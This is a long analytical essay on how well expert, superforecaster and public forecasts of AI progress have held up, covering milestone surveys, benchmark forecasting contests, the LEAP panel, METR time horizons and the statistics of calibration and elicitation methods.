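Four of the nine milestones arrived before the date in the table, none arrived late, and another four can't be judged because of how they are worded. A song may fool a casual listener but not a fan. Robots can fold some clothes, but whether that meets the milestone depends on how fast they must work and how varied the laundry is. A novel's sales depend on its publisher and on whether readers will buy a book by a machine. The forecast for the novel also moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in 2019.

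The theorem milestone arrived at least seven years before its forecast date if the results OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 count as publishable theorems. Those results are in a collection of manuscripts released with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which Klainerman (2026) cites in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* However, the survey's full description also requires the system to come up with the theorems itself, so solving problems that people have posed would not be enough.

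Evidence on the machine-learning paper milestone suggests the opposite. In 2026, researchers gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. Two attempts are too few to show that the milestone is out of reach, and a forecast date after 2033 leaves plenty of time to reach it.

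Little can be inferred about the forecasts from the absence of late arrivals, because only the two dates from 2016 could have been late by now. The other seven are still in the future. The definition of feasibility also means that an analyst can hardly ever confirm that a milestone is late. In the 2023 survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. A working system proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one doesn't prove the opposite, because the laboratories may not have tried to build it.

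Changes between surveys are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 received later dates in the later surveys. The survey method may explain some of this apparent pessimism during a period of fast progress. Grace and colleagues repeated the 2016 tasks whether or not they thought AI had already done them, and a fitted gamma curve puts all the probability after the day of the survey. A task that AI mastered in 2019 would therefore still have received a date after 2023 in the 2023 survey. A chip question has the same flaw unless it includes a bin for "already reached".

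The outcomes so far suggest that researchers underestimated how quickly AI would progress in language and programming, but provide no evidence that they did so for physical tasks. The four milestones reached early also count as fewer than four independent tests, because most of them resulted from the same advance in language models.

### Opinions since the 2023 survey

The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, so its dates reflect what researchers believed three years ago. Other forecasts have changed a lot since then. Grace and colleagues note that in 2023 Metaculus users expected general human-level AI in 2039, but by 2025 they expected it in 2031. Those forecasters are not mainly AI researchers and their question has different criteria, so we can't tell from this change how far a new survey's date would move.

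Researchers' impressions have changed too. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, describes how hard it has become to find a concrete task that colleagues are sure AI won't manage soon. Some of these colleagues expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, yet seem to live as they did before. If their beliefs are that strong, they should put most of their probability on the next few years. An essay can't show whether they would, and people often sound more certain in conversation than when they have to divide 100% among possible dates.

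*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023 Grace and colleagues had asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate than the current one while 39% chose a faster one. Researchers may have grown more worried, but the two surveys asked different questions and may have reached different people. Support for a slowdown is also a poor guide to the dates researchers expect. Someone may favour one because she thinks dangerous capabilities are two years away, or because she thinks they are 20 years away and wants to use the time.

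## AI benchmark forecasts that have been scored

Forecasts of benchmark scores are much easier to check than the forecasts of milestone dates in these surveys, because a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems and anyone can look up the best score an AI system had reached by a given day. The main contests asked for percentiles, curves or single best estimates instead of chips, so their results are better evidence about the forecasters than about the roulette method.

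### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts in subjects such as AI, biology and climate, and the rest were superforecasters, people selected for their accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had changed the other's views much.

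*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* shows that participants forecast numbers such as benchmark scores by giving values for percentiles from the 5th to the 95th. This is a version of the quantile method.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the organizers scored them that September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes. Three were results on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

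| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A benchmark score can take many values, so the first three rows only make sense as the probability forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. For calibrated forecasters, these figures would average about 50% over many questions, because half the outcomes would be above their medians. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more.

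AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) involved some luck. According to *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), a commentary from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If the exam had included two very hard problems, AI might not have won gold, and the forecasts would have looked better with the same technology.

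Across all the resolved questions, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on two questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

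Specialists in both AI and climate expected faster progress in their fields than superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore come from optimism about their own field, like that Dallow and colleagues saw among drug developers, rather than from a better understanding of how fast AI would improve.

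Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of tournament participants. But they did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the trend algorithm.

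The organizers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100. The scores so far do little to settle the large disagreement between superforecasters and experts about the distant future. In a survey at the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and experts gave 16%.

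### The jump on MATH

The tournament's participants could have learned from an earlier contest about MATH. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks on the platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people gave distributions for the best score on 30 June in each of the next four years. The prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question.

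The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% in June 2022. The result, less than a year after the forecast, was 50.3%, close to the 52% they had expected in 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Results on two benchmarks of image and video recognition were close to the forecasts, though progress was slightly slower than expected on the one that measures how well systems resist deliberately misleading images.

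Google's Minerva model set the record on MATH, and Google published the result on the day the question resolved. The previous best score was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. A benchmark record can stay flat for months and then jump, so whether a forecast proves too high or too low on a single closing date can be a matter of luck.

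A year later, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had made his own forecasts by then, and the scores fell at his 41st and 66th percentiles, respectively. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but again forecast much too low a score on MMLU.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but there is little evidence of improvement because nobody collected formal forecasts from researchers in the first year. Steinhardt had only his impression of what colleagues said in conversation, and he later suggested that written forecasts with a small reward for accuracy may be more careful than casual remarks. The record is also very short, with only two good forecasts from one researcher.

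News of Minerva also affected the 2022 tournament. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, barely above Minerva's recent score. They raised their forecasts a lot by the final stage. Some had probably not heard of Minerva's result when they first answered, and a short dossier of recent evidence would have fixed that.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better on most of the benchmarks in AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran the survey around the start of that year. The 421 respondents came mostly from its newsletter and X audience. According to Epoch AI's review, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030, much earlier than the researchers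 in the AI Impacts surveys did.

The table gives the best score just after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the median forecast for the end of 2025, and the result. The last column divides the forecast gain by the actual gain.

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
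| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents had expected the tasks to be hard without looking at the trend, and others had thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the reported result was 66.3%. The result was later corrected to 72.6%, which made the forecast nearly 13 points too low. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

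Respondents did worse on questions further from benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its models in several areas, which is close to asking whether AI would cross a capability threshold by a fixed date. The median probabilities of a rise were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose, so the Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, averaging 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed it from its list of risks.

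Biologists and superforecasters also misjudged how soon AI could help with dangerous biology. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting lab work.

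Most participants did not expect models to match such a team before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in 2025. A planner who trusted their dates would have kept using the 0.3% estimate for years after one of the conditions for the higher figure was met. A chips-and-bins version of the question would have needed single-year bins from the start and an "already reached" bin, since nobody had yet tested the newest models.

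### Checking a comparison of forecaster groups

More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared several groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only AI company leaders were generally too optimistic, by a modest amount. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025 and which Todd joined that August.

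Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure, and it was 94% by September 2026. Todd also compared forecasts of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Most people expected three hours, which AI reached in April, and Todd expected six.

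Todd's figure for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems, is less certain. He gives a best score of 53% at the end of 2025, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33%. The benchmark replaces its problems over time, so the two figures may refer to different sets. The set behind the 33% had only 15 hard problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. Either figure supports his conclusion, because the median expert had forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030.

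Todd counts three of his forecasts as within his stated ranges and two as misses, both of which predicted much slower progress than occurred. Some of the three had not reached their closing dates as of October 2026, and the forecast of $225 billion in annualized revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of the year may still prove too high. As with arrival dates, scoring forecasts early makes underestimates look more common than they are. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large for early scoring to explain.

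A study of 64 questions resolved by July 2021 found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster AI progress than occurred. A later analysis of AI forecasts on Metaculus, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cites the study.

Active Site, a research organization, ran a randomized trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the results, which suggests that the models had helped less than expected. Superforecasters' caution seems to make their forecasts more accurate when little changes, but less accurate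 when a technology improves quickly.

### Too late or too narrow

A forecast can be centred in the wrong place, as when someone expects a threshold in 2040 and it arrives in 2026. Forecasts can also be too narrow, as when they are right on average but their 90% ranges contain the outcome only half the time.

The tournament's figures give a rough way to separate the two. Domain experts gave a 21.4% chance to a MATH score at least as high as the actual one, so the outcome fell at their 78.6th percentile. On a bell curve, that is 0.79 standard deviations above the centre. The same calculation for the other scores gives these distances:

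| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.79 | 1.32 |
| MMLU | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| QuALITY | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Average distance | 0.54 | 1.21 |
| Average squared distance | 0.37 | 1.53 |

For calibrated forecasters, the average distance should be close to zero, because some outcomes would be above the centre and others below. The average squared distance should be close to one. The superforecasters' average squared distance was 1.53, smaller than the two to four that Del Negro and his coauthors found for economists forecasting one to two years ahead. The superforecasters' errors were not especially large for the uncertainty they stated, but all of them were in the same direction. This shared shift accounts for about 95% (1.21²/1.53) of their average squared distance and about 80% of the experts'.

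Individual participants could still have been overprecise, because there were only three outcomes and a group's distribution may be wider than those of its members. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, an estimate of how much computing a dollar buys was also outside the tournament's 90% range soon afterwards. Still, the main error on these benchmarks was where the distributions were centred, rather than how wide they were.

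Widening a distribution is a poor way to correct a median that is far off. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven in September 2026. For a log-normal forecast with a median of 2054 to have September 2026 just inside its 90% range, the range would have to extend to about 2520, which would make the forecast hard to fault but useless for planning.

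### What chips could have changed

Using chips would have removed one cause of narrow forecasts in Steinhardt's contest, which was that Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be. Several participants complained about this limit. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the MMLU result without it. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, used software without such a limit to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The score reached in 2022 was already at about their 75th percentile.

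A chip grid also rules out impossible answers. In the survey for 2025, some people forecast average scores on RE-Bench above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for each task. A grid that stopped at 1.82 would have shown them the limit.

Using bins would have shifted the forecasts, though not reliably towards the truth. Suppose Steinhardt's forecasters had placed chips in ten equal bins from 0% to 100%, and each forecast had been a mix of the forecaster's own belief, with a weight of 0.7, and an even spread over the bins, with a weight of 0.3. The even spread has a mean of 50%, so the mean of each forecast would have moved 30% of the way towards 50%.

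| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | With the pull of the bins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 23.9% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 55.0% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (misleading images) | 70.4% | 64.3% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 66.1% | 75.3% |

Two forecasts would have moved closer to the result and two would have moved further away. The bins would have helped most in the upper tail for MATH. A forecaster who believed there was a 2% chance of a score of 50% or more would have stated about 16% (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02), or roughly three chips. The result would then have fallen inside her 90% range, even though she understood AI no better. Bins improved people's ranges in the same way when Haran and colleagues asked about presidents.

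Better evidence is more likely to correct the centre of a forecast. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected this and given more weight to the recent, faster trend, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate. Before experts place any chips, a facilitator could show them how scores on older benchmarks rose after release. This would be just as useful if the experts were asked for quartiles instead.

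### How many outcomes are enough

A calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges should miss one time in ten. Over ten independent questions, the probability of three or more misses is

1 − (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸) = 1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194) ≈ 0.07.

Three misses in ten are therefore fairly good evidence of a problem, but the test often fails to detect one. A forecaster whose ranges contain the outcome only 70% of the time has a 62% chance of three or more misses in ten questions, so she would look acceptable 38% of the time. If the test instead used 30 independent questions and counted six or more misses as a failure, it would catch this overprecise forecaster 92% of the time. A calibrated forecaster would still fail about 7% of the time.

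Forecasting questions about AI benchmarks are correlated, because one advance can raise many scores at once. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best score rose from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. In 2023, GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and researchers set the record on MATH with a version of the same model. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together, perhaps because the benchmarks all partly measure the same general ability.

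As a simple model, suppose an unexpected advance happens in one year out of ten. Each of a forecaster's ten 90% ranges has a 55% chance of missing in such a year and a 5% chance in other years. Overall, each range misses 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10% of the time, so she is perfectly calibrated. The table compares her with a forecaster whose ten questions are independent.

| Misses in ten questions | Independent | Shared advances |
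|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 7% | 11% |
| Five or more | 0.2% | 7% |

If the questions were independent, five misses would be almost conclusive evidence that a forecaster was poorly calibrated. But when the same advances affect several questions, a calibrated forecaster would have five or more misses about once every 14 years. An analyst who saw only that year would probably conclude that her forecasts were far too narrow.

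The same problem affects the tournament's four AI outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and the forecasters were calibrated, the experts' average probability for what happened would be as low as 24.6% about 4% of the time, and the superforecasters' would be as low as 9.7% only about 0.1% of the time. If all four outcomes depended on a single advance, those chances would be about 25% and 10%. The true chances are somewhere in between, so there is reasonably strong evidence that the superforecasters expected too little progress, but only weak evidence that the experts did.

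Adding more benchmarks from the same year helps surprisingly little. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, an average over n outcomes is only as informative as an average over

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, ten questions count as 2.7 independent questions, and a hundred count as only 3.3. More forecasters do not solve this either, since all 421 people in the 2025 survey were forecasting the same five scores. That survey could not have tested the width of their distributions in any case, because, as the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains, the published forecast was just the median of everyone's medians.

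Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Spreading the questions over time makes them more informative. If surprises in different years were independent, 50 questions spread evenly over five years would be worth about 13.5 independent questions, compared with about 3.2 if all 50 were in one year.

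## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) spreads its questions over time, much as Sarma and colleagues recommend. The Forecasting Research Institute has sent panel members a new survey roughly every month since June 2025, and according to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, it plans to continue through 2028. Members do not place chips, but they answer one question in almost the same way.

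### The members and the question formats

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy. Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes per survey.

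Those who accepted the invitation differed from those who did not. Among the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of the people invited. Another difference was that 8% of respondents worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of the people invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences barely changed the main results.

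The type of expert made little difference either, and computer scientists forecast much as economists did. *Introducing LEAP* reports 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, of which 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

Members answer yes-or-no questions with a probability, and the institute scores them with the Brier score. For some numbers they give a single best estimate. For most others, such as a benchmark score, they use the quantile method and give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. If a member gives q as her α quantile and the outcome is x, her score is

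α(x − q) if x ≥ q, or (1 − α)(q − x) if x < q.

Lower scores are better. If a forecaster's 25th percentile is 10 points below the outcome, it adds 2.5 points to her score, and if it is 10 points above, it adds 7.5. The slope of her expected score is F(q) − α, where F is her own cumulative distribution. The rule is proper because her expected score is lowest when she reports the q that has probability α below it under F.

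The survey software rejects quartiles entered in an impossible order. A few members changed their answers after the check, but corrections and exclusions affected less than 1% of forecasts. In the numbered-ball experiment, by comparison, about 60% of people who stated fractiles contradicted themselves. A simple on-screen check therefore seems to provide much of the protection that bins do.

The researchers fit a beta or gamma curve to each member's three numbers and average the curves to get a distribution for the whole group, called a linear pool. For the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the pool has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and 53% of its variance comes from the members' own uncertainty. A typical member's standard deviation is then √(0.53 × 22²) ≈ 16 points, and the standard deviation of the members' means is about 15 points.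 Murphy and colleagues warn that the tails may be less reliable, since half of each member's probability lies outside the quartiles she gave. Most of their headline figures are medians of the members' medians, which don't depend on the fitted curves.

### Six levels of impact

The question that resembles a chip allocation uses a scale from the statistician Nate Silver, who ranks technologies by their effect on society. Members divide 100% among six levels according to how large AI's impact will be by the end of 2040:

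- Level 5 is a technology of the month, such as a leading brand of windshield wipers.
- Level 6 is a technology of the year, such as the videocassette recorder.
- Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards.
- Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.
- Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.
- Level 10 is an event that changes the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans.

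A grid with six bins and 100 chips would record the same answer. But the levels have no units, and the institute told members it would never resolve the question because it is subjective. Members could win prizes only for their explanations.

Experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined probability of 32% on average in mid-2025 and 35% by spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The choice of levels could matter more than that change. With a weight of 0.3 on an equal split across levels, merging the top two levels would lower their combined probability from 35% to about 31%, even if no expert's beliefs changed.

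The institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys, about nine months apart. It calculated each person's expected level, which is the average of the levels weighted by the probabilities that person assigned to them. It made the same comparison for the public.

| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
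| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Both surveys used the same six levels, so the pull towards equal shares cannot have caused the stated increases, but it may have made them smaller. An even spread has a mean of 7.5 in both years, so if it had a weight of 0.3 in the experts' answers, a stated rise of 0.20 would reflect a rise of 0.20/0.7 ≈ 0.29 in what they believed.

Many individual answers moved up or down in ways the averages don't show. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Some of those who moved down may have changed their minds about AI, but others may just have read "technology of the century" differently the second time. The level that each expert thought most likely shifted more clearly, with the share choosing level 8 rising from 38% to 53%.

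### A date that may never come

In spring 2026 the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two steps. Members first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it would.

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

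The median expert gave an 80% probability to the first question. For the second, the median answers were 2050 for the middle of the distribution and 2039 and 2065 for the quartiles. Because the years assume arrival, an analyst has to multiply by 80% to get the overall probability for each date:

P(by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

The same calculation fills a row of five bins.

| Period | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall | Out of 20 chips |
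|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2039 | 25% | 20% | 4 |
| 2040 to 2050 | 25% | 20% | 4 |
| 2051 to 2065 | 25% | 20% | 4 |
| 2066 to 2099 | 25% | 20% | 4 |
| 2100 or later, or never | – | 20% | 4 |

The overall probability reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 0.50/0.80 = 62.5%, halfway between the median and the upper quartile. The institute's heading refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", so a reader who overlooks the condition will think the panel expects AGI about seven years earlier than its answers imply.

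Multiplying medians is only an approximation, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Member | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it arrives | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The product of the medians is again 40%, but the median member gives only 20%, and the average is 34%. With other answers, the product of the medians could be too low. The institute could avoid this error by multiplying each member's two answers and then combining the products.

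Asking first whether the threshold will be reached, and only then when, may also distort the 80%. Yes-or-no questions pull answers towards 50%. If that pull has a weight of 0.3, an expert who believed 93% would state 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.93 ≈ 80%. Her probability of arrival by 2050 would then be about 46% instead of 40%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses the same form of question. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that this would happen by 2035 if it happened at all. The overall chance by 2035 is therefore about 31%, not 50%.

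### A forecast of 2027

Members of the AI Futures Project expect a similar threshold to be reached much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave chances of 35% to 65% that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. They define TED-AI as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

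TED-AI requires higher performance than the panel's AGI, so on performance alone it should not arrive earlier. Yet the median expert on the panel gave AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. The extra conditions in the panel's question explain some of the gap. A company could build an expensive TED-AI for its own use well before it sold such a system and most panelists agreed that the system met the definition.

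The November forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If s is the probability of a slowdown, the overall probability is

P = (1 − s) × P(arrival without a slowdown) + s × P(arrival with one).

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a slowdown, s, is 30% and that a slowdown would rule out arrival before 2028. The range of 35% to 65% then falls to about 25% to 46%. This is still higher than the probability the panel gave for a period twelve years longer, so the condition cannot account for most of the disagreement.

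The group had changed its mind within three months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%.

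They then discarded the simulated futures in their model that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining ones, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A company reaches this threshold when it would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

If the speed-up is 1.7 times, the group's earlier distribution was centred too low or was too narrow. But METR's range is wide, and the true figure may have been less surprising. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The panel answered six months earlier, so new evidence may explain some of the difference between the two sets of forecasts.

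### The length of software tasks

METR also measures the outcome of one of the panel's short-term forecasts. It gives AI models tasks that people have already completed and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 80% time horizon is the task length at which this curve gives the model an 80% chance of success.

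The horizon at 80% success is much shorter than the one at 50%. For example, if the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, a model with even odds on 12-hour tasks has odds of 2 to 1 on six-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on three-hour tasks.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, nearly the same threshold as in the invented chip example. The median forecast was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

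Members also forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The survey closed on 11 May, so a few members may have known the result when they answered.

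Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4/1.5) ≈ 1.18 doublings. Spread over the 8.4 months to the end of the year, that is one doubling about every seven months. METR's plot had shown one about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace the horizon would reach

1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) ≈ 6.4 hours.

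The panel expected progress to slow. The May result represented nearly 90% of the doublings the panel expected, with more than seven months left. Todd, who forecast six hours with a range of about five to nine, judged in October that his forecast was on track.

The year-end figure will depend on METR's tasks as well as on the models. METR expanded its tasks in January and acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the change slightly altered the quantity it was estimating, and that relatively few tasks were still too hard for the newest models. By METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had nearly exhausted the expanded set too. If a model passes almost every task, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to 80%, so curves with very different horizons can fit the same results.

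In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR could not use those tasks to put an upper bound on the model's abilities, although it thought the model was roughly on trend.

METR also has limited staff time, and it says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model some time after release or skip it. A very capable model released in December might therefore not count towards the forecast until the following year, or at all.

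In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described METR's next update, which also reported that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. A forecaster could correctly predict long time horizons on software tasks and still be wrong about how much work AI can take over. Organizers who ask about time horizons should name the version of the task set they will use to resolve the question, because a new set can change the answer without any new model.

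### Solving a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous unsolved problems. By mid-2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts' forecasts, made in August and September 2025, of when AI would solve or substantially assist in solving another.

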